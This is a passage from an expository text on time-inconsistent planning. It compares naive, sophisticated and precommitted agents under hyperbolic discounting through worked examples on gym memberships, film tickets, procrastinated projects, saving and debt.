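The index changes what the agent predicts it will do at the gym. Suppose that it simulates the visit on day 0 and that α is high enough for noise not to matter. The naive agent simulates the visit at delay 1, values exercising at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, and predicts that it will exercise. The sophisticated agent simulates the visit at delay 0, gets −16 + 30/2 = −1, and predicts that it will go home, which is what both agents would really do. The index doesn't affect the day-0 weights each agent puts on what it predicts, because the delay in the EU term is j + 1 for both. If the sophisticated agent could be sure of exercising, it would also value the visit at 2.

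The precommitted agent fits the same scheme, although Evans and colleagues do not include it. It predicts its choices the same way the naive agent does, but its predictions are correct because it never resets the delay to zero.

| Agent | Delay when simulating the next choice | Delay when acting on day t |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | j + 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 |
| Precommitted | j + 1 | t |

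For an exponential discounter without noise, these differences do not matter, because delay does not change which option is best. Skalse and Abate prove that, under exponential discounting, a policy is precommitted, naive or sophisticated exactly when it is optimal in the ordinary sense.

### Existence and uniqueness

Skalse and Abate prove that all three kinds of policy exist for any discount function if the number of steps has an upper limit. They need a condition like this because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity. With no limit on the number of steps, a hyperbolic discounter would assign infinite value both to 1 unit a day and to 2 units a day, and so could not rank them.

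If the number of steps is limited, an agent never has to randomise. Naive and sophisticated agents can also follow a rule that depends only on the current state, but a precommitted agent sometimes has to know what day it is. Suppose a precommitted agent can take 2 units now or 3 units the next day. If it faces this choice on day 0, it compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it first faces the choice on day 2, it still uses its day-0 weights, so it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. Naive and sophisticated agents take the 2 on both days.

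The action values Q_N and Q_P are always unique. Several plans may tie for best, but they all have the same value, and the formula needs only that value. A sophisticated agent's action values can depend on how it will break a tie. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent with k = 1 can take 1/2 on day 0 or carry on. If it carries on, it can take 1 on day 1 or wait for 2 on day 2. On day 1 it will be indifferent, since 2/2 = 1. On day 0 it is not indifferent about what it will do on day 1, because the 1 is worth 1/2 to it and the 2 is worth 2/3. Two different policies are therefore sophisticated:

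- The agent expects to wait on day 1, so it values carrying on at 2/3 and carries on.
- The agent expects to take the 1 on day 1, so it values carrying on at 1/2, the same as stopping, and stops.

Mixing these policies half and half does not give a sophisticated policy. An agent that will wait half the time on day 1 values carrying on at 7/12, so it should always carry on, but under the mixture it stops half the time. Skalse and Abate get a single answer by assuming that the agent chooses with equal probability among tied options. A naive agent doesn't need this assumption because it expects to break the tie in the way it now prefers, so it values carrying on at 2/3 and carries on.

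If the process is certain to end but has no upper limit on its length, a simple sophisticated policy may not even exist. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can set off on a path that gives a reward of 100 after 29 steps, or first collect a reward of 1 and almost certainly return to the same choice two steps later. Setting off is worth 100/30, or about 3.3. If the agent knows it will always collect the 1, collecting is worth about 3.0, so it would do better to set off. If it knows it will set off next time, collecting once more is worth about 4.1, so it would do better to delay. Neither "always set off" nor "always delay" is therefore sophisticated, and a sophisticated agent that uses the same rule each time it faces this choice has to randomise. The naive agent delays every time, always intending to set off soon.

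### Who would pay for commitment

Suppose on day 0 someone offers the sophisticated agent a contract that makes it impossible to skip the gym after buying a membership. Without the contract, the agent goes home and gets 0. With it, the agent can buy the membership and exercise, which is worth 1 on day 0, so it would pay up to 1 unit for the contract.

The naive agent would pay nothing, as with the contract in the $100 or $110 example, and would pay nothing for any restriction in any problem of this kind. It values its situation at the maximum of V_0 over all the plans open to it, and removing options can lower that maximum but never raise it. The sophisticated agent values its situation at the V_0 of the plan it predicts it will follow, which may not be the maximum. Removing an option can lead it to predict a plan with a higher V_0.

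A precommitted agent would not pay either, since it will exercise anyway, and neither would an exponential discounter, which has no reversal to guard against. An agent may also refuse because it wants to keep its options open in case it learns something. A refusal to pay is therefore weak evidence of naivety. Willingness to pay is more informative, because the agent must expect to act later against its current preferences.

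The contract can fine the agent for skipping the gym instead of forbidding it to skip. At the gym, the agent prefers going home to exercising by 1 unit, so a fine of more than 1 makes it exercise. The sophisticated agent would gladly accept a fine of 2 and never pay it, but a fine of 0.5 would be useless to it because it would still skip. The naive agent would accept either fine in return for a trivial sign-up gift, since it does not expect to pay. The fine of 2 would happen to make it exercise, but with the fine of 0.5 it would go home and pay.

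Without a contract, an agent that foresees a reversal sometimes acts earlier than it would like. Sarver gives the example of a task that the agent must do on one of three days. The cost is immediate and the reward comes later, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1:

| Day of doing the task | Reward | Cost | Value seen from day 1 | Value seen from day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 | – |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | (18 − 8)/2 = 5 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
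| 3 | 18 | 13 | (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5 | (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5 |

On day 1, both agents most want to do the task on day 2. The naive agent waits, but on day 2 it prefers to wait again, and it does the task on day 3, for an undiscounted total of 5. The sophisticated agent foresees that if it waits, it will not do the task until day 3, so it does the task on day 1, for a total of 9. Doing the task on day 2 would have given a total of 10, so the sophisticated agent would pay for a contract that committed it to that day.

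Writers differ on why the precommitted agent keeps to its plan. In *Mean-Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Controls*, Wang and Yong (2025) suppose that the agent recognises the plan may stop being optimal and uses a commitment device if it needs one. Skalse and Abate's agent simply sticks to the preferences it had at the start. Both agents act in the same way and fit the definition.

### What naivety is not

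Several other things can make an agent miss out on a large later benefit. The gym example separates most of them from naivety.

Steep discounting makes an agent care less about the benefit, but does not make it mispredict what it will do. An exponential discounter with a γ of 0.5 neither buys a membership nor plans to. A naive hyperbolic discounter buys a membership and then skips exercising only if k is between 0.875 and about 1.59. With a lower k, it exercises. With a higher k, it discounts the benefit so steeply, even on day 0, that it never buys, so its naivety does no harm.

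An agent with a short planning horizon ignores everything beyond a certain number of steps. Skalse and Abate treat this as another discount function, with d(t) = 1 up to some limit and 0 after it. If the agent looks one step ahead, then on day 0 it counts the effort of exercising but not the benefit, so it does not buy a membership. If someone gave it one, it would count both on day 1 and exercise. The naive hyperbolic discounter instead buys a membership and then skips exercising, which no choice of horizon produces in this example. Short horizons do cause reversals in other problems, and an agent with a short horizon can be naive or sophisticated about them. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which keeps planning to collect its reward at the next step and never does, is naive.

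Random error can make any agent buy a membership and then skip the gym. Evans and colleagues keep error apart from naivety by giving it its own parameter, α. With α = 1, the softmax rule gives these probabilities in the gym example:

| Agent (k = 1, α = 1) | Expects to exercise if it buys | Buys | Exercises if it has bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 88% | 68% | 27% |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 39% | 27% |

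The noisy sophisticated agent sometimes buys by mistake, but it knows how likely it is to exercise. The naive agent usually buys and then usually goes home, which an exponential discounter with softmax noise cannot do. The exponential discounter skips exercise more often than not only if −16 + 30γ is negative, but then buying is worth less than going home, so it buys less than half the time. Noise could therefore explain a single wasted membership, but not a regular habit of wasting them.

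Noise complicates the definitions slightly. In Evans and colleagues' recursion, the naive agent applies softmax to values that the delay has already shrunk, so it expects its distant choices to be more random than they will be, even under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate instead simplify by applying softmax only to the present choice and computing the value of what follows as if the agent will make no more mistakes.

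An agent's values themselves can also change. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) studies agents whose goals depend on their current situation. In one example, a government managing its national debt dislikes both making fiscal adjustments and ending up far from its current level of debt. As the debt drifts, so does the target, and the government abandons its old plans even though it does not discount at all. The government can naively plan as if today's target were permanent, or it can foresee that the target will move. Naivety is therefore a mistake about future choices, whatever causes those choices to change.

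In the gym example, the agent's utilities stay the same. Exercising has a disutility of 16 and a benefit of 30 whichever day we ask, and only the delays before them change. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo show that the contrast with changing goals depends partly on how we describe the agent, because we can count the time as part of the agent's situation and treat non-exponential discounting as a special case of changing goals. The two are still observably different, because a hyperbolic discounter's choices have the time invariance that Halevy tested, while those of an agent that has stopped caring about fitness do not.

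### How often the agent re-plans

The naive agent re-plans at every step, but the definition does not specify how long a step is. If the agent in the gym example re-planned only every second day, it would buy on day 0, exercise on day 1 without reconsidering, and finish with a total of 13. It would still have the same false belief about its preferences, but it would exercise before it could act on the new ones.

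When an agent acts continuously, we can vary the time between plans and see the effect. Suppose the agent that had food for three days now has 100 units for eight days and eats continuously, with utility equal to the logarithm of its rate of eating and k still 1 per day. Its best plan is again to eat in proportion to its weights, so with T days left it plans to eat a share ln(1 + h)/ln(1 + T) of its remaining food in the next h days. It follows this plan for h days and then makes a new one.

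| The agent makes a new plan | Food left after four days |
|---|---|
| never (precommitted) | 26.8 |
| every two days | 21.8 |
| every day | 18.0 |
| every 12 hours | 15.5 |
| every hour | 12.7 |
| continuously | 12.4 |

Each new plan gives the most weight to the present, so the agent eats faster the more often it reconsiders. This effect levels off as h, the time between plans, shrinks. The agent's rate of eating approaches its remaining food divided by ln(1 + T), so re-planning every minute instead of every hour would make almost no difference.

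Mathematicians who work in continuous time define naive behaviour as the limit of re-planning at ever shorter intervals. Wang and Yong divide the time available into intervals. At the start of each one, the agent computes the best plan for all the remaining time and follows it until the next interval begins. They prove that the agent's behaviour converges as the longest interval shrinks to zero. The expected squared gap between the agent's path and the limiting path shrinks at least in proportion to the longest interval. The inconsistency in their model comes from goals that involve the agent's current expectations, such as keeping the variance of final wealth low, rather than from hyperbolic discounting. But the limit has a simple form that shows what constant re-planning does. The precommitted agent responds both to the current state and to the state it expected when it made its plan. The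 naive agent has only just made its plan, so the current state takes the place of that old expectation.

Wei and Yong (2025), in *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon*, treat non-exponential discounting directly. They object that a naive agent would have to change its action at every instant to keep it optimal, which they call "practically impossible". This is a fair objection to taking the limit literally, but in the food example an agent that reconsiders every hour already behaves almost as the limit predicts. Its behaviour differs more from that of an agent that reconsiders every few days. A modeller who divides time into days assumes that the agent reconsiders once a day, and this assumption alone makes the difference between 18.0 and 12.7 units of food left at the halfway point.

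## What a naive agent does: delay, early indulgence and unfinished projects

The agent in the gym example broke its plan once, but over several weeks a naive agent can repeat this mistake. The result depends on whether the unpleasant or the pleasant part of a task comes first. O'Donoghue and Rabin analyze this for a task that a person must do exactly once.

### A task done once

The agent has a fixed number of weeks to do a task. Each week they either do it or wait, and they cannot commit to a later date. If they have not done it before the last week, they must do it then. Doing it in week t brings a reward v_t and a cost c_t. Discounting is quasi-hyperbolic with δ = 1, so the agent multiplies all future rewards and costs by β and does not discount them further.

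Writing a report has an immediate cost and a later reward. Seeing a film has an immediate reward, and any cost comes later. In week t, the agent compares these values:

| | Doing it now | Doing it in a later week s |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cost | βv_t − c_t | β(v_s − c_s) |
| Immediate reward | v_t − βc_t | β(v_s − c_s) |

A consistent agent has β = 1 and picks the week with the highest v − c. The naive and sophisticated agents below both have β = 1/2. An indifferent agent does the task.

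### The report and the free ticket

A cinema is showing a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next Saturday, a great one the week after and a Johnny Depp film in the fourth week, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the agent. The agent must spend one of these Saturdays writing a report and miss that week's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the agent writes it, so only the missed film matters.

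| Week | Cost of writing now | Cheapest later week | Naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | week 2, at 5/2 = 2.5 | waits |
| 2 | 5 | week 3, at 8/2 = 4 | waits |
| 3 | 8 | week 4, at 13/2 = 6.5 | waits |
| 4 | 13 | – | writes |

The consistent agent writes the report in week 1. The naive agent keeps planning to write it the following week and so misses the best film.

The sophisticated agent works backwards. It knows that in week 3 it would rather wait, since 6.5 is less than 8. Waiting in week 2 would therefore mean missing the Depp film, so it would write the report then, since 5 is less than 6.5. Knowing this, it can safely wait in week 1 and write the report in week 2.

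Now suppose the agent has no report to write, but has a free ticket for one of the four films and cannot afford another. The consistent agent waits for the Depp film. In weeks 1 and 2 the naive agent also plans to wait for it, because its discounted value, 13/2 = 6.5, is more than the 3 or 5 from going immediately. In week 3 the naive agent uses its ticket on the great film, because that film's immediate value of 8 is more than 6.5.

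The sophisticated agent does worse. It knows that in week 3 it would give in and see the great film. In week 2, waiting would therefore get it only the great film, worth 4 at that point, so it would take the good film for 5. In week 1, waiting gets it only the good film, worth 2.5, so it uses the ticket on the mediocre film. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to a prisoner's dilemma played a known number of times. Players who expect no cooperation in the last round have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. They call acting too soon "preproperation".

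### The same films with a hyperbolic curve

With d(t) = 1/(1 + t) and t in weeks, next week's film keeps half its value, as it did with β = 1/2, but later films keep less than half. The reward for the report arrives on a fixed date, so it still does not affect when the agent writes.

| Week | This week's film | Next week's | In two weeks | In three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.67 | 3.25 |
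| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | – |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | – | – |

An agent with a report to write wants to miss the film with the lowest number in the row. In each of the first three weeks that is next week's film, so the naive agent keeps putting the report off and again writes it in week 4. An agent with a ticket wants to see the film with the highest number. In week 1 that is the Depp film, at 3.25, so the naive agent waits. In week 2 it is the good film, at 5, so the agent goes then, a week earlier than with β = 1/2.

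| | Consistent | Sophisticated | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, β = 1/2 | week 1 | week 2 | week 4 |
| Report, hyperbolic | week 1 | week 1 | week 4 |
| Ticket, β = 1/2 | week 4 | week 1 | week 3 |
| Ticket, hyperbolic | week 4 | week 1 | week 2 |

The curve also changes when the sophisticated agent writes the report. In week 2 it would now wait, even though it knows that this means missing the Depp film, because that film is two weeks away and has a discounted value of only 4.33. In week 1 the film's discounted value is 3.25, which is more than the 3 the agent gives up by writing the report that week, so it writes the report immediately.

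When the naive agent uses its ticket depends on k. It goes in week 4 if k is below 0.625 per week, week 3 if k is between 0.625 and 0.8, week 2 if between 0.8 and about 1.11, and week 1 if higher. We therefore can't predict the week from the hyperbolic shape of the curve alone, or from the fact alone that an agent halves the value of next week's film.

The agent's choice also depends on when the reward arrives. If the reward came a week after the agent finished the report, waiting would delay both the cost and the reward, and the hyperbolic agent would write the report in week 1 for any reward above 3. With β weights and δ = 1, moving the reward from one future week to another makes no difference.

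### Why the agents act in this order

O'Donoghue and Rabin's first proposition is that a naive agent never acts earlier than a consistent agent when costs are immediate, and never acts later when rewards are immediate.

The proof uses the naive agent's belief that it will behave like the consistent agent from next week. Both agents therefore compare acting now with the same later date, the one with the highest v − c. Call that highest value M. The consistent agent acts now if v − c is at least M. With an immediate cost, the naive agent acts now only if βv − c is at least βM, or

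v − c/β ≥ M

With an immediate cost, the naive agent's condition for acting is harder to satisfy than the consistent agent's, because dividing by β makes the cost larger, so whenever the naive agent would act, the consistent agent would too. With an immediate reward, the naive agent's condition is v/β − c ≥ M, which is easier to satisfy than the consistent agent's.

This result holds less reliably for a hyperbolic agent, which also discounts later future weeks relative to earlier ones. It may do an unpleasant task early because it wants the reward sooner.

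The second proposition is that the sophisticated agent never acts later than the naive one, whether costs or rewards are immediate. Both agents value the possible dates the same way. The naive agent acts now only if acting now is at least as good as acting on any later date. Those dates include the one on which the sophisticated agent expects to act if it waits, so the sophisticated agent acts now as well. This argument works for any discount function.

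When rewards are immediate, the sophisticated agent acts first, the naive agent second and the consistent agent last, apart from ties. The naive agent acts last when costs are immediate, but the other two can come in either order. In Sarver's three-day task, the sophisticated agent acted a day before the consistent agent would have, to avoid putting the task off longer.

The naive agent may act before the last week if the payoff from acting varies at random from week to week, because an earlier week's payoff may be high enough. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) proves that, with such payoffs, even a partially naive agent never becomes less likely to act as the deadline approaches.

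### Doing it twice

The second proposition fails if the agent has to do the task more than once. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in which the agent can do the task at most once a week over three weeks. The immediate rewards are 6, 11 and 21 in successive weeks, there are no costs, and β = 1/2.

| Times the agent must do it | Consistent | Sophisticated | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | week 3 | week 1 | week 2 |
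| Twice | weeks 2 and 3 | weeks 2 and 3 | weeks 1 and 2 |

Suppose the naive agent has two tickets. In week 1 it plans to use them in weeks 1 and 3, which it values most highly at 6 + 21/2 = 16.5, so it uses one immediately. In week 2 it prefers 11 now to 21 a week later, which it values at only 21/2 = 10.5, so it uses the other. It gets 17 in total instead of the 27 it planned.

The sophisticated agent foresees this. If it uses a ticket in week 1, it will use the other in week 2, which is worth only 6 + 11/2 = 11.5. If it waits, it will have two tickets and two weeks left, and will have to use one in each. That is worth 11/2 + 21/2 = 16, so it waits. With a single ticket, waiting could not protect it in this way. (With the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, all the naive and sophisticated dates in the table stay the same.)

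The sophisticated agent can even wait longer than the consistent one. If we add an earlier week with a reward of 12, the consistent agent uses its two tickets in weeks 1 and 4, the naive agent in weeks 1 and 3, and the sophisticated agent in weeks 3 and 4.

The naive agent is easier to predict than the sophisticated one. With more tickets, it still goes in every week it would have gone with fewer, and it adds other weeks. At any point, it has used at least as many tickets as the consistent agent if rewards are immediate, and has done no more tasks if costs are immediate. The sophisticated agent uses its ticket in week 1 if it has only one, but if it has two, it uses neither that week. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that if the tickets were dollars, this agent would spend less today because it had become richer.

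### Why naive agents start projects and drop them

When a task takes more than one sitting, the agent can also do some of the work and then stop. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, study a project with two stages, whose immediate costs are c₁ and c₂. Once both are complete, the project yields a benefit of v every day from the next day on. The agent can complete one stage a day and has no deadline. With δ close to 1, the project is well worth doing.

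Suppose a naive agent has completed the first stage. Finishing today instead of tomorrow would bring one more day of benefit, worth βv now. Putting it off until tomorrow would lower the present weight of the cost from c₂ to βc₂, a saving of (1 − β)c₂. The agent therefore finishes today only if

c₂ < βv/(1 − β)

The same limit applies to c₁, since putting off the start also loses a day of benefit. If the agent waits today, it will wait every day, because it will face the same choice tomorrow.

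With β = 0.9 and v = 1, the limit is 9. Here are three projects that each cost 16 in total:

| First stage | Second stage | Naive agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | finishes |
| 12 | 4 | never starts |
| 4 | 12 | starts but never finishes |

A consistent agent and a sophisticated one would both finish all three projects. The naive agent stalls at the first stage that requires too much effort. In the last project, it puts in 4 units of effort because it expects to put in the remaining 12 the next day. That day, finishing immediately would mean a loss of 12, while waiting another day would mean a loss of 11.7 (0.9 × 12 in effort plus 0.9 in lost benefit). So it waits, still intending to finish tomorrow.

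This differs from skipping the gym, where on day 1 the agent preferred going home to exercising. The agent with the unfinished project would rather finish today than never, but would always prefer to finish tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin reserve the word "procrastination" for this pattern. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) instead distinguishes procrastination, where the person eventually finishes with much more effort or expense, from abandonment.

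A naive agent can waste a great deal of work if a project ends with a hard step. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a project that needs 1,000 days of 8 units of effort each and one day of 16. If the limit is 9 and the hard day has to come last, a naive agent would do all 1,000 easy days and never finish.

Naive agents also tend to choose schedules that leave most of the work until last, which makes them more likely to abandon a project. Suppose a project takes 12 hours over two days, with at most 8 hours on either day, and every hour is equally unpleasant. Present bias makes the agent want to leave as much as possible for the second day, so it plans 4 hours and then 8. If the most it will do on the second day to finish the project is 7 hours, it works the first 4 hours and then quits, though it would have finished a project with two six-hour days. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that a firm might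 do better to impose almost any schedule than to let employees choose. This advice is weaker if people work less efficiently on long days, because the agent then has its own reason to spread the work more evenly.

If unfinished work goes stale, the agent may pay for the first stage repeatedly. Suppose that an agent that does not finish the day after starting must redo the first stage. Waiting now costs it two days of benefit and another c₁, so it finishes if

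c₂ < β(2v + c₁)/(1 − β)

With c₁ = 4, the limit on the second stage's cost rises from 9 to 54. The threat of losing its work therefore makes the agent finish the project whose stages cost 4 and 12. But if the second stage costs 60, the agent redoes the first stage every other day and never finishes.

Having several projects helps a little, because each day's delay postpones all of them. Suppose the first stage of each project takes 4 units of effort and the second takes 40. With up to four such projects, the naive agent starts them all and finishes none. With five or more, it finishes all but four.

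O'Donoghue and Rabin also model a student looking for a dissertation topic. Exploring a topic lowers the student's utility by 20 and reveals the topic's daily benefit, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Writing the dissertation lowers utility by 95. With δ = 0.9999 and a present bias of only 1% (β = 0.99), a naive student explores between 15 and 16 topics on average, chooses one, and has only a 48% chance of ever writing it up. A consistent student (β = 1) explores about as many topics and always finishes.

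Some foresight can leave an agent worse off. A partially naive agent may foresee enough of its own delay to start a project promptly, but not enough to finish it. It then wastes effort that a fully naive agent that never started would have saved.

The curve's shape matters more here than it did in the cinema. With δ close to 1, the quasi-hyperbolic agent sees no advantage in moving a cost from tomorrow to the day after, so it plans to pay tomorrow a cost that it would not pay today. A hyperbolic agent does see some advantage. Its limit for finishing today is v/k, but it starts the first stage only if

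c₁(1 + 2k) + c₂ < v/k + v

A purely hyperbolic agent starts the project and then stalls only if c₂ is at least v/k, and it starts such a project only if c₁ is less than v, one day's benefit. With k = 1/9, which gives tomorrow the same weight of 0.9, the agent never starts the project that costs 4 and 12, because each day its best plan is to start in exactly a week. Purely hyperbolic agents can waste larger amounts when the dates are fixed, as with the gym membership. But when the agent can choose its own dates, repeated delay after a costly start depends on a sharp difference in weight between today and all later days.

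### Saving

Saving has an immediate cost, since the agent gives up consumption now for consumption later. The agent that had food for three days was in effect a saver with logarithmic utility and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. It planned to consume 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of its wealth but consumed 6/11, 10/33 and 5/33, as a sophisticated agent would also have done. To see why foresight makes no difference here, let x be the share the agent consumes on day 1, and let a be the fraction of the rest that it expects to consume on day 2. It values this on day 1 at

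ln x + (1/2)·ln(a(1 − x)) + (1/3)·ln((1 − a)(1 − x))

The logarithms turn products into sums, so this equals ln x + (5/6)·ln(1 − x) plus terms that contain only a. The best x is therefore 6/11 whatever a is. The naive agent expects a to be 3/5, and the sophisticated agent correctly expects 2/3, but both choose the same x.

Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend the result for logarithmic utility to utilities of the form c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), where c is consumption and θ measures how strongly the agent dislikes uneven consumption. Logarithmic utility is the case θ = 1. They prove that with the same wealth, the sophisticated agent saves at least as much as the naive one if θ is above 1, and at most as much if θ is below 1. This is true for any positive discount weights and any finite number of periods. O'Donoghue and Rabin had noted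 in a 1999 footnote that the logarithmic result suggested this pattern.

With the same three weights as before, Groneck and colleagues' formulas give these shares for the first day:

| θ | Naive agent consumes | Sophisticated agent consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 43.7% |

The sophisticated agent knows that it will later divide its savings in a way it now dislikes, so it expects less utility from them than the naive agent does. If θ is below 1, this makes each extra unit of savings less valuable, and the sophisticated agent saves less than the naive one. If θ is above 1, the agent cares more about avoiding very low consumption on the last day, so each extra unit becomes more valuable and it saves more. At θ = 1, the expected loss does not depend on how much it saves, so both agents save the same amount.

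Groneck and colleagues argue that understanding one's present bias does not always lead to more saving, because a sophisticated agent has to respond to what its equally sophisticated future selves will do. They put published estimates of θ at about 0.5 to 2, so the evidence does not settle whether sophistication raises or lowers saving. The differences in the table are tiny, but they can grow over a lifetime. In their life-cycle model with θ = 2, the sophisticated agent consumes 0.8% less than the naive one at the start and 1.4% more at the end. With θ = 0.5, the differences are much larger.

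The theorem holds only if the share of wealth an agent consumes does not depend on how wealthy it is. The theorem still holds when investment returns are uncertain, but not when wages are uncertain or borrowing is limited. In those last two cases, what the agent saves today can change the fraction it consumes tomorrow, and only the sophisticated agent takes this into account. Groneck and colleagues show that naive and sophisticated agents can then save different amounts even with logarithmic utility, contrary to an earlier claim by Salanié and Treich about income risk in the last period.

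### How to predict a naive agent

To predict a naive agent, we can run its planning procedure ourselves, recording only the first action of each plan and measuring delays afresh each time. The recorded actions are the prediction. Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, has the agent re-plan every period, but a forecast should use the dates on which the agent really reconsiders. For the hyperbolic agent with a free ticket, the procedure gives:

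| Week | Best plan | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | see the Depp film in week 4 | wait |
| 2 | see the good film now | use the ticket |

If someone asks this agent in week 1 which film it will see, it will sincerely name the Depp film. Its answer correctly predicts that it will wait this week, but is wrong about what it will do after that. Beyond the current week, a naive agent's stated plan shows how it now ranks its future options and is not a reliable forecast of what it will do. Averaging the plans stated in different weeks would not help, because the agent with the report announces week 2, then week 3, then week 4, and only the last announcement is right.

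For a partially naive agent with quasi-hyperbolic weights, we first work backwards to find what a sophisticated agent would do if it had the β that this agent expects to have, and then use the agent's true β to choose today's action. If events are random, we have to repeat the calculation for every state the agent might reach, because a plan made before a surprise is a poor guide to what the agent will do after it.

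If nothing changes from one day to the next, we can predict what a naive agent will do by working out its plan once. Suppose the agent has an unfinished project with no deadline, and its best plan is to finish tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, its best plan will again be to finish the following day, so it will never finish.

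## How costly naive planning can be

A naive agent that puts off a task may lose only a little each day, but the losses add up. Measuring them requires a fixed standard, because the agent's own ranking of outcomes keeps changing. O'Donoghue and Rabin use long-run utility, the sum of utilities without present bias, although not everyone accepts this standard. They imagine a period before the first one, in which the agent has nothing to decide and gives all later periods equal weight. In that period, the agent values doing the task in week t at v_t − c_t. Its loss is the highest available value of v − c minus the value it actually gets.

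### Small losses that add up

If there is no limit on rewards and costs, one decision can do any amount of harm. An agent with β = 0.99 will take an immediate reward of 100 million in return for a delayed cost of 101 million. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore cap every reward and cost at an amount X, so that no agent can lose more than 2X. They then find the worst losses for agents with a slight present bias:

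| | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate costs (Proposition 3) | approaches 2X | at most (1 − β)X/β |
| Immediate rewards (Proposition 4) | at most (1 − β)X/β | approaches 2X |

With X = 100 and β = 0.9, the smaller loss is about 11 and the larger one is 200. As β rises toward 1, the smaller loss approaches zero but the larger one stays at 200.

The smaller figure is the most that an agent can lose by a single decision. With immediate costs, an agent prefers a later week s to the present week t only if βv_t − c_t < β(v_s − c_s), which we can rearrange as

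(v_t − c_t) − (v_s − c_s) < (1 − β)c_t/β

A sophisticated agent knows which week s will be, so it accepts a loss of this size only once. A naive agent predicts s wrongly, so when the predicted week comes, it waits again and accepts another loss.

Suppose β = 0.9 and the agent has 60 weeks to do a task that brings a later reward of 100. The task costs 1 in week 1 and 10% more each week until the cost is capped at 100 in week 50. The reward then falls by 10 a week, reaching zero in week 60. (This is a version of the schedule in O'Donoghue and Rabin's proof.) In week 1, the naive agent compares a cost of 1 now with 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 next week, and waits. It makes much the same comparison every week until week 50. From then on, waiting another week lowers the discounted reward by 9 but the discounted cost by 10, so the agent still waits. In week 60 it does the task at a cost of 100 and gets no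 reward. This leaves it 199 worse off than if it had done the task in week 1 for a net gain of 99, although no single delay reduced its payoff by more than 10.

The sophisticated agent does this task in week 2 and loses 0.1. It knows that if it let week 2 pass, it would not act until week 4, when the cost would be 21% higher, and 0.9 × 1.21 is more than 1.

When rewards are immediate, a sophisticated agent, which foresees its changes of preference, can lose far more than a naive one. Suppose each agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows by 10% a week from 1 in week 1 to 97 in week 49, then reaches 100 in week 50, the last week. Both agents value any later reward at 0.9 times its size. The naive agent expects to wait for the 100, so it compares each week's reward with 90 and takes the 97 in week 49. The sophisticated agent knows it would take the 97 in week 49, so in week 48 it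 would compare 88 with 0.9 × 97, or about 87, and take the 88. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, so it takes 1 in week 1. Compared with waiting for the 100, the naive agent loses 3 and the sophisticated agent loses 99. Adding delayed costs to the early rewards can bring the sophisticated agent's loss close to 200.

O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against reading these limits too literally. A person might learn from breaking the same plan 59 times, though O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that people can know they are always too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one. They also suspect that a little uncertainty about one's own β might weaken the sophisticated agent's backward reasoning.

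Some losses do not depend on the long-run standard. Suppose a task has rewards of 1, 8 and 0 in three successive weeks and costs of 0, 5 and 1, with the costs felt immediately. With β = 1/2, the naive agent skips week 1 because it plans to act in week 2, which it values at (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5. In week 2, acting is worth 8/2 − 5 = −1 and waiting is worth −1/2, so it waits again. In week 3 it incurs a cost of 1 for no reward, when it could have had a reward of 1 at no cost in week 1. This outcome is worse than acting in week 1 whatever weights we put on the different weeks, and O'Donoghue and Rabin note that no agent with consistent preferences would reach it.

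### Plans as paths through a graph

Most tasks involve more than choosing a date. Kleinberg and Oren's *Time-Inconsistent Planning* represents a task as a graph in which each node is a state of progress, each edge is a step with a cost, and no route returns to a node it has left. The agent must get from a start node to a goal. At each node, it counts the next edge at full cost and every later edge at β times its cost. It takes the first step of the route with the lowest total, then compares routes again from the next node.

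In one of their examples, the agent has β = 1/2 and a choice of three routes:

| Route | Costs of its three edges | True total | Total as seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The agent sets out on route B. At the end of the first edge, which B and C share, the rest of B looks like 8 + 4 = 12 and the rest of C like 2 + 8 = 10, so the agent switches to C, the most expensive of the three routes.

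Repeated delay can cost far more than this. Suppose finishing a task costs 1.5^i on day i, waiting is free, and β is still 1/2. Finishing tomorrow always seems 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times as costly as finishing today, so the agent keeps waiting. If the deadline is day 10, it finishes then at a cost of 1.5^10, or about 58, instead of 1 on day 0. A pure hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 also halves tomorrow's cost, so it also waits until day 10.

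A naive agent keeps putting off a task if the task's disutility grows by a factor of less than 1/β per day. With a milder bias, the disutility must therefore grow more slowly, and it takes longer to become large. Few chores get 50% harder every day, but unpaid debts grow by a constant proportion. An agent with β = 0.9 might owe $100 at 2% interest a month and treat each dollar it pays as one unit of disutility. It compares paying $100 now with paying $102 next month, which it discounts to about $92, so it waits. It makes the same choice every month, and if the lender allows this, it will owe almost eleven times as much after ten years.

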